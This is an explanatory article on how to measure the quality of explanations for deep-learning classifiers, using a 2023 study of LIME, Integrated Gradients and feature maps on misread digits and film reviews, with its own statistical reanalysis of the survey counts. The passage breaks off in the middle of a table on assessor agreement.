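# Do human judgements of understandability measure the quality of explanations for deep learning systems?

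## What is measured when people judge an explanation?

Explainable AI research develops techniques for telling people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Different techniques can explain the same output differently, so researchers need a measure of quality to compare them. They often use human judgement, showing explanations to a group of people, the assessors, and recording which explanations the assessors accept. The 2023 paper *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, by Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, compared three techniques by counting how often software-engineering researchers selected each one's explanation as a possible cause of a model's mistake. Such counts are easy to collect, but it is harder to say what they measure, because people use "a good explanation" in at least four senses, and assessors can judge only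 some of them by looking at an explanation.

### A misread digit

One image in that study shows a handwritten 5. The upper part of the stroke nearly closes into a loop, as it would in a 9, and a digit-reading deep neural network misclassified the image.

The network receives the image as a 28 by 28 grid of brightness values, or 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for each of the ten digits, and the system outputs the digit with the highest score. A system that sorts inputs into fixed classes is called a classifier. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over tens of thousands of labelled examples until the network's outputs are mostly correct. This network classified 99.8% of its test digits correctly. Engineers call the errors misbehaviours,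 meaning outputs that depart from what the system should do.

Anyone with the file can inspect every weight, but a typical weight doesn't correspond to a feature a person could name, such as a "closed loop", and each score depends on a great many weights at once. Engineers call such networks black boxes because a full list of the multiplications behind a result, such as the misread 5, would be accurate but useless. An explanation technique replaces that list with something short: a heatmap over the pixels, a few words, or the values of some named features.

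High accuracy alone does not remove the need to explain a classifier's predictions. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was 94% accurate on posts it had not been trained on. An explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

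### How LIME, Integrated Gradients and feature maps work

LIME, the technique behind that finding, needs no access to the inside of a model. It only sends the model inputs and records the outputs. For the misread 5 it first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as super-pixels (for a text, the units are words). It then makes many altered copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the network's score for the class in question on every copy. Finally it fits a simple linear model to those scores, with one weight per patch, by minimising

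$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches the copy keeps, $f(z)$ is the network's score, and $g(z')$ is the sum of the weights of the patches that remain. The factor $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ makes copies close to the original $x$ count more, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. The weights are the explanation, and LIME limits how many patches can have one because people can't take in hundreds. If greying out the patch that closes the loop sharply lowers the score for the wrong digit, that patch receives a large positive weight.

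Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge LIME's limits. Patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone does not belong to any single patch. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it. LIME also gives slightly different explanations from one run to the next, because the altered copies are random.

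Integrated Gradients does look inside the network. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes a little, and it seems a natural measure of how much a pixel matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show where it fails. Take a function of one variable that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives $x$ no credit for an output that $x$ alone produced. Their remedy is to add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, usually a black one), to the actual input:

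$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $x'_i$ is its brightness in the baseline, $F$ is the network's score, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

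With a black baseline, the formula gives zero attribution to any pixel that is black in the image, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. The digits in this dataset are light strokes on a black background, so the heatmap can mark a stroke that is present, such as the one that closes the loop, but never a gap where a stroke is missing.

Feature maps start from human judgements instead of from the network. For *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), three of the paper's own authors looked at 30 digits and agreed that they varied in boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They then rated another 600 images on five-point scales, and the team searched for formulas that reproduced the ratings. The number of light pixels correlated 0.67 with rated boldness, a measure of the gaps between strokes correlated 0.90 with discontinuity, and the slope of a line through the digit correlated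 0.43 with rotation. The best formula for smoothness reached only 0.05, and the raters had agreed on only 66% of the pilot images, so the team dropped that feature. The remaining formulas are the axes of a grid. Every image falls into one cell, and the share of misclassified images in a cell indicates how risky that combination of features is for the network.

For a single misread 5, an assessor in the 2023 study saw feature values describing how bold, broken and tilted the digit was. Those values come from the image alone, so they would be the same for a different network that misread the 5 for a different reason. The network affects a feature map only through the failure rates of whole cells. LIME and Integrated Gradients instead depend on what the network does with that image. The two kinds of explanation answer somewhat different questions, but counting assessors' choices puts both in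 one ranking.

### Four meanings of quality

An assessor who accepts the heatmap for the misread 5 is reporting that the explanation makes sense or points to a believable cause. Zohdinasab and colleagues define their own measure in nearly those terms. This quality is called judged understandability here, but much of the literature calls it plausibility.

Faithfulness, also known as correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's output. A researcher has to alter the model or its input to investigate faithfulness, for instance by erasing the highlighted pixels and checking whether the classification changes.

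An explanation may also help people predict what the model will do. In a forward simulation test, participants receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. Their accuracy serves as a measure of understanding. An explanation may also help people do a task, such as repairing the network or deciding when to overrule it, in which case the measure is how well they do the task.

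These four differ in kind. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that correctness describes an explanation while understanding describes the state of a user, so improving one does not necessarily improve the other. Sun (2026) likewise treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility as complementary dimensions, each needing its own test, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

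The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters most for choice counts, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw it most firmly in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They consider a system in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies a reason for each of a model's decisions. The generator will become good at producing the sort of reason people give, but nothing ties that reason to the model's computation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case if a judge reads it beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes it for the model's reasoning.

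From this they conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. Anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The argument seems right for judgement by inspection, the kind questionnaires collect. An assessor looking at the misread 5 knows what a 5 and a 9 look like but nothing about the network's weights, so can judge whether the highlighted stroke would mislead a human reader but not whether it misled the network. The argument is weaker when a researcher has built the model so that the true cause is known in advance, as Baer and colleagues did with a simulated classifier, but then the evidence comes from how the model was built and doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

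An explanation that helps users is not necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the heatmap looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, though they would learn nothing from the heatmap about how the model works.

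Choice counts can also mislead when an accurate explanation looks senseless. The explanation of the newsgroup classifier looked senseless, which revealed that the model was bad. An assessor who rejected it for not making sense would have marked down the technique for describing a bad model accurately. Sundararajan and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they looked for an empirical test of their own method. They found none that could separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving explanation technique, so they turned to mathematical axioms. The problem is most acute when explaining misbehaviours, because the model has by definition done something odd.

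Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every technique to have counter-examples. They call for measuring how faithful a technique is for particular models and inputs.

### Levels of evaluation

Researchers can look for evidence of quality in settings that differ greatly in cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort these settings into three levels that the field still uses:

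| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople, doing a simplified task | Participants choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program scores explanations by a formal criterion, such as how few features they use |

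Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system in its intended use. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such experiments should include human-written explanations as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation needs fewer resources and suits more general claims, provided the simplified task keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally grounded evaluation needs the fewest, and they recommend it mainly for criteria that experiments with people have already validated. Baer and colleagues note, however, that most technical work relies on computational scores and that user studies are comparatively rare.

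The choice-count study therefore did something that much of the field omits. But the level of an evaluation does not determine which kind of quality it measures. Choosing between explanations and predicting the model's output are both human-grounded tasks, but only the predictions can be wrong, because the choices are opinions. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe forced choice between two explanations as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". The 2023 questionnaire was similar, except that assessors could select several explanations or none.

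### Reliability and construct validity

The term "face validity" comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure constructs, attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. The understandability of a heatmap is also a construct, and any measure of it must meet the same two demands.

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when the occasion, the questions or the assessors change. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework into the study of computational systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, follows them in defining reliability as the stability of scores over time. For choice counts, stability across assessors matters at least as much, because if another thirty people would have ranked the techniques differently, the ranking is little evidence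 about the techniques themselves.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is said to capture. A measure can be reliable, giving consistent results, and still lack it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for attributes that have no single standard to check against, so researchers have to assemble a pattern of evidence instead. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains in its summary of the theory that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, never to the test itself. A count of assessors' choices can therefore be a valid measure of what they found believable without being a valid measure of why the network erred.

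That summary also describes two threats that the psychologist Samuel Messick identified. A measure may leave out part of the construct. For example, a count of assessors' choices leaves out faithfulness, if "quality" is meant to include it. Scores may also depend on something outside the construct. Assessors might prefer a coloured heatmap to a row of feature values because it is easier to take in, regardless of how much it shows about the mistake.

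Three checks help to detect such failures:

- **Convergent validity:** the measure should agree with other measures of the same thing. Techniques with high choice counts should also do well when assessors rate clarity on a scale or describe the cause in their own words.
- **Discriminant validity:** the measure should stay apart from measures of different things. If choice counts simply followed how attractive the pictures were, they would fail.
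- **Predictive validity:** the measure should forecast outcomes that the construct ought to influence. If understandability means what the word suggests, people who see the preferred explanations should be better at anticipating the network's next error.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Studies of explanations do not always pass them. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports a user study that compared explanations in sentences with highlighted words for a detector of fake reviews. Its rating scales were reliable, with Cronbach's alpha between .71 and .88. Alpha runs up to 1 and shows how closely the answers within one scale move together. But on a ratio that compares correlations across scales with correlations within them, many pairs of scales exceeded the usual ceiling of .85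 to .90, so participants were largely giving the same answer on scales meant to measure different concepts. The paper keeps the scales separate because each was internally consistent and earlier work treats the concepts as distinct. That defence is weak, because neither reason shows that these participants distinguished the concepts, and the data suggest that they mostly did not.

Face validity requires much less than any of this, only that a measure appear to measure the right thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) holds that a measure can be discarded if it fails this test, but that passing is almost no evidence that it is valid. For explanations, it is doubtful that even failing justifies discarding a measure, as the newsgroup classifier shows.

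### Two senses of matching humans

Zohdinasab and colleagues use the name "Matches with Human" for their count of assessors' choices. In their 2023 study, a match occurs when an assessor sees an explanation and selects it. The name can be confusing because other researchers use similar words for a different procedure, in which people mark the parts of an input they consider important without seeing any explanation, and a program then computes how much the explanation overlaps with their marks. Sun describes this kind of agreement with human highlights as a common stand-in for plausibility.

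The two procedures can give different results for the same heatmap. An assessor who sees the explanation first may be persuaded by it, and may notice the nearly closed loop in the 5 only because the heatmap highlights it. Marks made beforehand avoid that influence, but scoring against them penalises a technique whenever the model relies on something people overlook. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly on a leaf. If a heatmap is scored by how much of it falls inside a box drawn around the butterfly, it loses points for highlighting the leaf, even if the network used the leaf too.

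Overlap is even harder to interpret when the network makes a mistake. Somebody who marks the important parts of a 5 will probably mark what makes it a 5, whereas an explanation of the error has to show what made the network output another digit. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human-provided labels because they reflect people's ideas of what the model should do, which pulls the evaluation back towards plausibility. Overlap scores also cannot rank the three techniques in the 2023 study, because a feature map highlights no pixels.

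In a third procedure, researchers generate artificial data, plant the decisive region themselves, and compare a heatmap with that region. This resembles measuring overlap with human marks, but the standard comes from the design of the data rather than from anyone's opinion. Baer and colleagues caution that even this standard assumes the model learned to use the planted region, and that a model can reach high accuracy without doing so.

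## What did the study that counted assessors' choices do and find?

Zohdinasab and colleagues studied whether different techniques explain the same misbehaviours in similar ways, and how understandable people find the explanations. They addressed the first question with a computation over 500 misclassified inputs, and the second with two ten-question surveys, which produced the counts of assessors' choices.

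### Two systems and 500 mistakes

One of the two systems is the network that misread the 5. Its training images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The other, also a neural network, labels film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. It classified 88.0% of its test reviews correctly.

The team gathered 250 images of fives that one network mistook for other digits, and 250 positive reviews that the other network mistook for negative ones. It drew the reviews at random from 1,924 misread ones in the test set and 663 artificial ones. The digit network was so accurate that its test set contained only 11 misread fives, so two programs that generate test inputs supplied the rest. DeepJanus, which makes random changes to the shape of an existing digit, supplied 35. Sinvad, which alters the compressed description of a digit that a generative network has learned,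 supplied 204. About 96% of the digit images were artificial.

The feature maps for digits used the boldness, discontinuity and rotation measures from *DeepHyperion*. For reviews, the team chose three features of its own: the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. The verb count was a rough indicator of the text's complexity.

### How the techniques group the mistakes

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared how the techniques group mistakes, because no program can directly compare a heatmap over pixels with a row of feature values. They treated two techniques as similar if both put the same mistakes together. In a feature map, each filled cell is a group. For LIME and Integrated Gradients, a clustering algorithm grouped inputs with similar heatmaps, using either the full heatmaps or versions that another algorithm had compressed to two numbers each. The seven possible combinations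 of features, plus three versions of the heatmaps from each of the other two techniques, make 13 configurations.

The similarity score builds on Gini impurity, the probability that two randomly drawn members of a group belong to different groups under the other technique:

$$GI(D, A) = 1 - \sum_{i} p_i^2$$

Here $D$ is a group produced by one technique, $A$ is the other technique's set of groups, and $p_i$ is the share of $D$ that falls into group $i$ of $A$. The similarity is one minus the average impurity of all the groups. Because the result depends on which technique supplies $D$, the team calculated it both ways and kept the higher value. A score of 1 means that every group from one technique lies entirely inside a group from the other.

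Feature maps had an average similarity of 0.65 with Integrated Gradients and 0.64 with LIME. A group of 100 inputs would score about 0.65 if the other technique split it into groups of 77 and 23, since 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65. Individual comparisons ranged from 0.39 to 0.94. Zohdinasab and colleagues consider the averages low and conclude that the techniques group the mistakes differently.

That is probably right, but the score is hard to interpret because it isn't corrected for chance. If one technique put every input in its own group, all its groups would be pure and the similarity would be 1, whatever the other technique did. The 0.94 comes from comparing 44 Integrated Gradients groups with only five orientation cells. The 44 groups average fewer than six images each, and groups that small are often pure by chance. Some difference was also to be expected, because only the heatmaps depend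 on what the network does with each image. A difference between groupings also can't show which of them, if either, reflects why the network erred.

### The surveys

For the human part, the team selected software-engineering researchers as assessors and published one survey for each system. Assessors had up to a week to answer and could complete each survey only once. The digit survey drew 29 responses and the review survey 19, which the abstract reports as 48 questionnaires. Because the same person could answer both surveys, the number of assessors is between 29 and 48.

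Each digit question showed a misread 5 with its three feature values and two heatmaps, one from LIME and one from Integrated Gradients. Each review question showed the feature values and two bar charts, one from each of the same techniques, with up to ten influential words per chart. The assessors learned the correct class and that the computer had got it wrong. They then selected any explanations that made sense to them as a possible reason for the mistake. They could select up to three, or none.

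The paper describes the ten survey images as a random selection from MNIST. If this is literally true, they were ten of the 11 misread fives in the test set. Nearly all the digits in the grouping analysis were artificial, so the survey and the grouping analysis would have used largely different images.

### What the assessors chose

The table shows how many assessors chose each option. Each assessor could choose several explanations, so a row can add up to more than the number of assessors. FM stands for feature map and IG for Integrated Gradients.

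| Question | Digits: FM | Digits: IG | Digits: LIME | Digits: none | Reviews: FM | Reviews: IG | Reviews: LIME | Reviews: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
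| 7 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 71 | 87 | 64 | 108 | 74 | 125 | 60 | 25 |
| Share of answers | 24% | 30% | 22% | 37% | 39% | 66% | 32% | 13% |

Ten questions with 29 assessors make 290 answers for digits, and ten with 19 make 190 for reviews. Dividing a technique's choice count by the number of answers gives its match-with-human rate, the percentage in the last row. (For LIME on reviews, the paper rounds 31.6% down to 31%.)

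Integrated Gradients was the most popular technique for reviews. It led the other two on nine of the ten reviews, and more than half of the assessors chose it on eight. The digit results were much closer. Integrated Gradients and feature maps each led on four images, and LIME led on two. On five of the ten images, more assessors chose "none" than any single technique.

Digit question 2 shows the 5 whose upper stroke nearly closes into a loop. Of the 29 assessors, 23 chose Integrated Gradients, whose heatmap marked the pixels that round off the top of the digit and close the loop, and only one chose none of the explanations. On question 9, 17 assessors chose none of the explanations and only one chose Integrated Gradients.

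Assessors split almost evenly on review question 8. The feature values showed that the review contained more negative than positive words, and the Integrated Gradients chart included the word "stupid". Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that assessors found both reasons convincing, which is a reasonable guess, but the counts don't show why assessors chose as they did.

According to the abstract, experts found none of the explanations useful in 28% of cases. This figure pools the two surveys, which had 108 and 25 "none" answers, or 133 out of 480. Neither system had a rate close to 28%. The digits survey has more weight in the pooled figure because more people answered it; weighting the surveys equally would give 25%. The abstract also uses the word "useful", but the survey question was about explanations that made sense.

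### Why the reviews may have done better

Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that explanations were more understandable for text than for images. The counts fit that conclusion, but the surveys differed in other ways. The image survey showed heatmaps over images, while the text survey showed bar charts of words. The text classifier could only misclassify a review as negative, but the image classifier could misclassify a 5 as any of nine other digits. The mistakes may also have differed in kind, since a network with 99.8% accuracy tends to fail on unusual images, while one with 88% accuracy also fails on fairly ordinary reviews.

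The settings for LIME also differed, with 100 altered copies of each image and 5,000 of each review. The smaller number is not necessarily a mistake, since an image with few patches needs fewer copies than a review with hundreds of words, but it may have made the digit heatmaps less stable. It can't fully explain LIME's low counts, because LIME also came last on reviews.

### Are the techniques complementary?

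The study's main conclusion is that the techniques complement each other. The evidence is the differences in grouping and how rarely assessors chose a feature map and a heatmap together for the same digit. For digits, 36 answers accepted only the feature map, 58 only Integrated Gradients and 45 only LIME. Feature maps and Integrated Gradients appeared together in 24 answers, and feature maps and LIME in 14. Combined with the totals in the table, these figures imply that 179 answers accepted at least one technique and that 139 of those accepted exactly one. They also imply that three answers had neither a choice nor a "none", presumably because assessors skipped the question. For reviews, assessors more often chose a feature map together with a word chart.

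If the techniques are usefully complementary, each should explain mistakes that the others miss. Digit questions 1 and 2 fit that pattern. On question 1, 12 assessors chose the feature map and 2 chose Integrated Gradients, while on question 2 the counts were 5 and 23. On question 4, however, 6 assessors chose the feature map, 7 Integrated Gradients, 5 LIME and 14 nothing. They were all looking at the same mistake, so the differences in their answers came from the assessors. Low overlap between choices can therefore come from disagreement among assessors as easily as from complementary techniques.

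According to the paper, among the digit answers in which assessors accepted at least one explanation, they chose high-level explanations (feature maps) about as often as low-level ones (heatmaps). This holds only when each heatmap technique is counted separately. The overlap figures show that assessors accepted at least one heatmap in 143 answers and the feature map in 71. Assessors had two heatmaps to choose from and only one feature map, so neither way of counting compares the two levels fairly.

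Zohdinasab and colleagues also conclude that existing techniques are not good enough, particularly for images, and call for better ones. They planned a larger evaluation with more techniques and tasks, and with experts from industry.

### The limits the authors list

The paper's section on threats to validity covers the choice of features, the techniques' settings, the use of only two systems, and the selection of one technique for each type of explanation. It also mentions randomness in some of the techniques and in the clustering. The team addressed this by averaging over repeated runs, but only in the grouping analysis. Each survey question showed a single LIME result, although LIME's output varies from run to run.

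None of the listed threats concerns whether the explanation an assessor chooses shows the true cause of the mistake. The authors discuss construct validity only in connection with features and settings, and don't ask whether choice counts measure what they are meant to measure. The list also omits that every survey image was a 5 and every review was positive. Feature maps might do better or worse on another digit, such as one that the network confuses with its neighbours mainly because of its slant.

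### Other studies that ask people to judge

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) had already counted preferences between explanations. Crowd workers gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualisations of image features associated with a network's failures. They said whether a heatmap, an image altered to strengthen the feature, both or neither helped most, and chose neither in only 7% of the answers. The workers were judging what a feature was, which is probably easier than judging why a network made a mistake. They also described the features in their own words, which gave the researchers evidence beyond preferences.

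Studies of software-engineering tasks have used ratings to compare LIME with SHAP, another technique that scores how much each part of an input contributes to the output. In *Studying the Explanations for the Automated Prediction of Bug and Non-Bug Issues*, Ledel and Herbold (2022) rated explanations by whether they matched the raters' expectations and helped them understand the model. SHAP did better, partly because its explanations were less ambiguous. *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026) invited 17 experienced researchers to rate the same two techniques on five-point scales, and LIME received the higher mean scores. For confidence, for example, LIME scored 3.70 and SHAP 3.50. Many of the raters found SHAP harder to interpret. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models and raters differed, but they suggest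 that a ranking based on one group's judgements may not hold for another group or task.

The choice count does not seem to have been widely adopted, and Riccio and Tonella, who worked on the study, have since asked people different questions. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), which Riccio co-wrote, 364 crowd workers identified the digit or object in artificial images. Two people saw each image, and the team discarded cases where they disagreed about whether it was valid and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The 2023 paper describes no comparable checks. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) presents a method that groups test inputs by their features. Its human study compared the groups with people's own sorting of the inputs, and the two were most consistent when the images were easy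 to interpret.

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola, Riccio and colleagues, 2025) describes a test generator that uses an explanation, either a heatmap or a set of word scores, to choose which part of an input to alter. The team counted how many failures this exposed. On digits, the program found up to 125% more failures than DeepJanus, which alters inputs at random. People judged whether the altered inputs were still valid, but the result did not depend on anyone finding the explanations convincing. If altering the highlighted regions makes a network fail sooner than altering random ones, the explanations must carry some information about what the network relies on.

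## Do the counts rank the techniques reliably, and do the assessors agree?

Integrated Gradients had the highest choice count in both surveys, 87 for digits and 125 for reviews. The ranking of the techniques is reliable only if it would reappear in a repeat of the study with other misread inputs and other assessors. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which is about human ratings of machine translation, calls this property stability. Zohdinasab and colleagues report neither a margin of error for the counts nor a measure of how far the assessors agreed. This section gives this reference's own estimates of both, calculated only from their table.

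### Ten questions, not 290 answers

The digit survey collected 290 answers, but they all concern the same ten images. The 23 assessors who chose Integrated Gradients on question 2 were all judging the same heatmap. Another 29 people would probably have liked it too, but we would learn little from their answers about how the technique does on another misclassified 5. A claim about techniques in general rests on ten observations, one per question, and adding assessors only makes the measurement on each question more precise.

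Answers from the same person are also correlated. Someone who dislikes rows of numbers may reject the feature map ten times, and those ten rejections mostly reflect that single preference.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, showed that ignoring such links can produce false findings in studies of programs that summarise text. They surveyed 58 papers and found that most of those that tested for significance used tests that assume independent judgements. They then simulated studies in which all the programs were equally good, so a test at the 5% level should have given a significant difference in only 5% of trials. When the same three raters judged summaries of all 100 documents, the standard tests gave a significant difference in about 40% of trials.

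Some studies of explanations use the right unit of analysis, which is the explanation rather than the individual rating. For *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected 2,004 sets of ratings from 167 people on 85 counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. They averaged the ratings for each explanation and treated each explanation as one observation, which left 25 or 30 observations per dataset. They acknowledged that samples this small could reliably detect only large effects.

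### Which rankings hold

To compare two techniques, subtract one count from the other on each question. For Integrated Gradients and feature maps, the ten digit questions give differences of −10, 18, 3, 1, 12, −1, 4, −4, −4 and −3. Their average $\bar d$ is 1.6 assessors and their standard deviation $s$ is 8.2. The usual 95% interval for an average of $n = 10$ observations is

$$\bar d \pm 2.26\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 1.6 \pm 5.9$$

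or about −4.3 to 7.5. The factor 2.26 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of questions. Because the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with either technique being the more popular one on misread fives in general.

The next table repeats the calculation for every pair. It gives each lead in assessors per question, out of 29 for digits and 19 for reviews.

| Comparison | Average lead | 95% interval | Questions led |
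|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: Integrated Gradients over feature maps | 1.6 | −4.3 to 7.5 | 5 of 10 |
| Digits: Integrated Gradients over LIME | 2.3 | −3.7 to 8.3 | 6 of 10 |
| Digits: feature maps over LIME | 0.7 | −1.9 to 3.3 | 6 of 10 |
| Reviews: Integrated Gradients over feature maps | 5.1 | 1.6 to 8.6 | 9 of 10 |
| Reviews: Integrated Gradients over LIME | 6.5 | 3.8 to 9.2 | 9 of 10 |
| Reviews: feature maps over LIME | 1.4 | −0.7 to 3.5 | 7 of 10 |

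For digits, the survey doesn't establish any order among the three techniques. Integrated Gradients leads feature maps 87 to 71 only because of the image in question 2. Without that image, feature maps lead 66 to 64. Each of these two techniques leads the other on five images, and the median difference is zero.

The lead of Integrated Gradients is real, at least for reviews like these. Its largest margin is on question 7, where 14 assessors chose it and none chose the feature map, but without that question it still leads 111 to 74. If the two techniques were equally likely to lead on any review, a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The order of the other two techniques remains uncertain.

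Splitting the survey in half gives another check, which doesn't depend on how the differences are distributed. There are 126 ways to divide ten questions into two sets of five, and each set can be treated as a smaller survey. For reviews, Integrated Gradients beats feature maps in both halves of all 126 splits. For digits, it does so in only 52 splits, while in 68 each technique leads in one half, and in the remaining 6 the techniques tie in one half.

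The choice of unit greatly affects the intervals. Treating the 290 digit answers as independent would give an interval of about −0.5 to 3.7 for Integrated Gradients over feature maps, roughly a third of the proper width. The 290 answers carry about as much information on this comparison as 47 independent ones would. For Integrated Gradients over LIME, the same mistake gives an interval from just above zero to 4.6, which an author could report as a statistically significant lead, but the proper interval extends well below zero.

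Even the proper intervals are approximate, because there are only ten questions and the calculation treats them as a random sample of similar mistakes. The intervals also treat the assessors as fixed, so they leave out some variation that a repeat with new people would add. That variation can't be estimated from the table, which doesn't show who gave which answer. Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between people and between items together, but these models need the individual answers.

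### More choices per answer for reviews

The match-with-human rates are also hard to compare between the two surveys, because assessors ticked more explanations per answer for reviews than for digits, and more ticks raise the rates of all the techniques together. Excluding the "none" answers, assessors ticked an average of 1.2 explanations for digits (222 choices in 182 answers) and 1.6 for reviews (259 in 165). One reason may be that two word charts for the same review can list many of the same words, so a person who accepts one has grounds to accept the other.

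The higher match-with-human rates for reviews than for digits don't show that feature maps or LIME are particularly suited to text. Feature maps' rate rises from 24% for digits to 39% for reviews, but their share of all the explanations chosen falls slightly, from 32% to 29%. LIME's rate likewise rises from 22% to 32%, while its share falls from 29% to 23%.

The "none" answers avoid this problem, since an assessor could give only one per question. They made up 37% of the answers for digits and 13% for reviews. With questions as the unit of analysis, this difference of 24 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 10 to 38 points. Assessors did find something acceptable more often for the reviews, but the surveys differed in too many ways to attribute this to the text.

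### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

A ranking compares the techniques' total counts, so it doesn't show whether two assessors gave the same explanation the same verdict. The usual measure of agreement among more than two assessors is Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. It corrects the observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance.

Fleiss assumed that each person puts each item into exactly one category, whereas these surveys allowed several choices. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*, handle such data by treating every category as a separate yes-or-no decision. If $x$ of $J$ assessors choose a technique on question $i$, the share of pairs of assessors who agree about it is

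$$P_i = \frac{x(x-1) + (J-x)(J-x-1)}{J(J-1)}$$

The first term in the numerator counts pairs who both chose the technique, and the second counts pairs who both left it out.

On digit question 2, 23 assessors chose Integrated Gradients and 6 did not. The 29 assessors form 406 pairs. In 253 of these both people chose it and in 15 neither did, so 268 pairs (66%) agree. The average agreement over all ten questions, $P_o$, is also 66% (0.659).

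Much of that agreement would occur anyway. Assessors chose Integrated Gradients in 30% of answers, and two people who ticked it at random at that rate would agree with probability $P_e = 0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$. Kappa is the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the assessors achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.659 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.19$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less.

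| Survey and technique | Share of answers choosing it | Pairs that agree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: Integrated Gradients | 30% | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Digits: feature maps | 24% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
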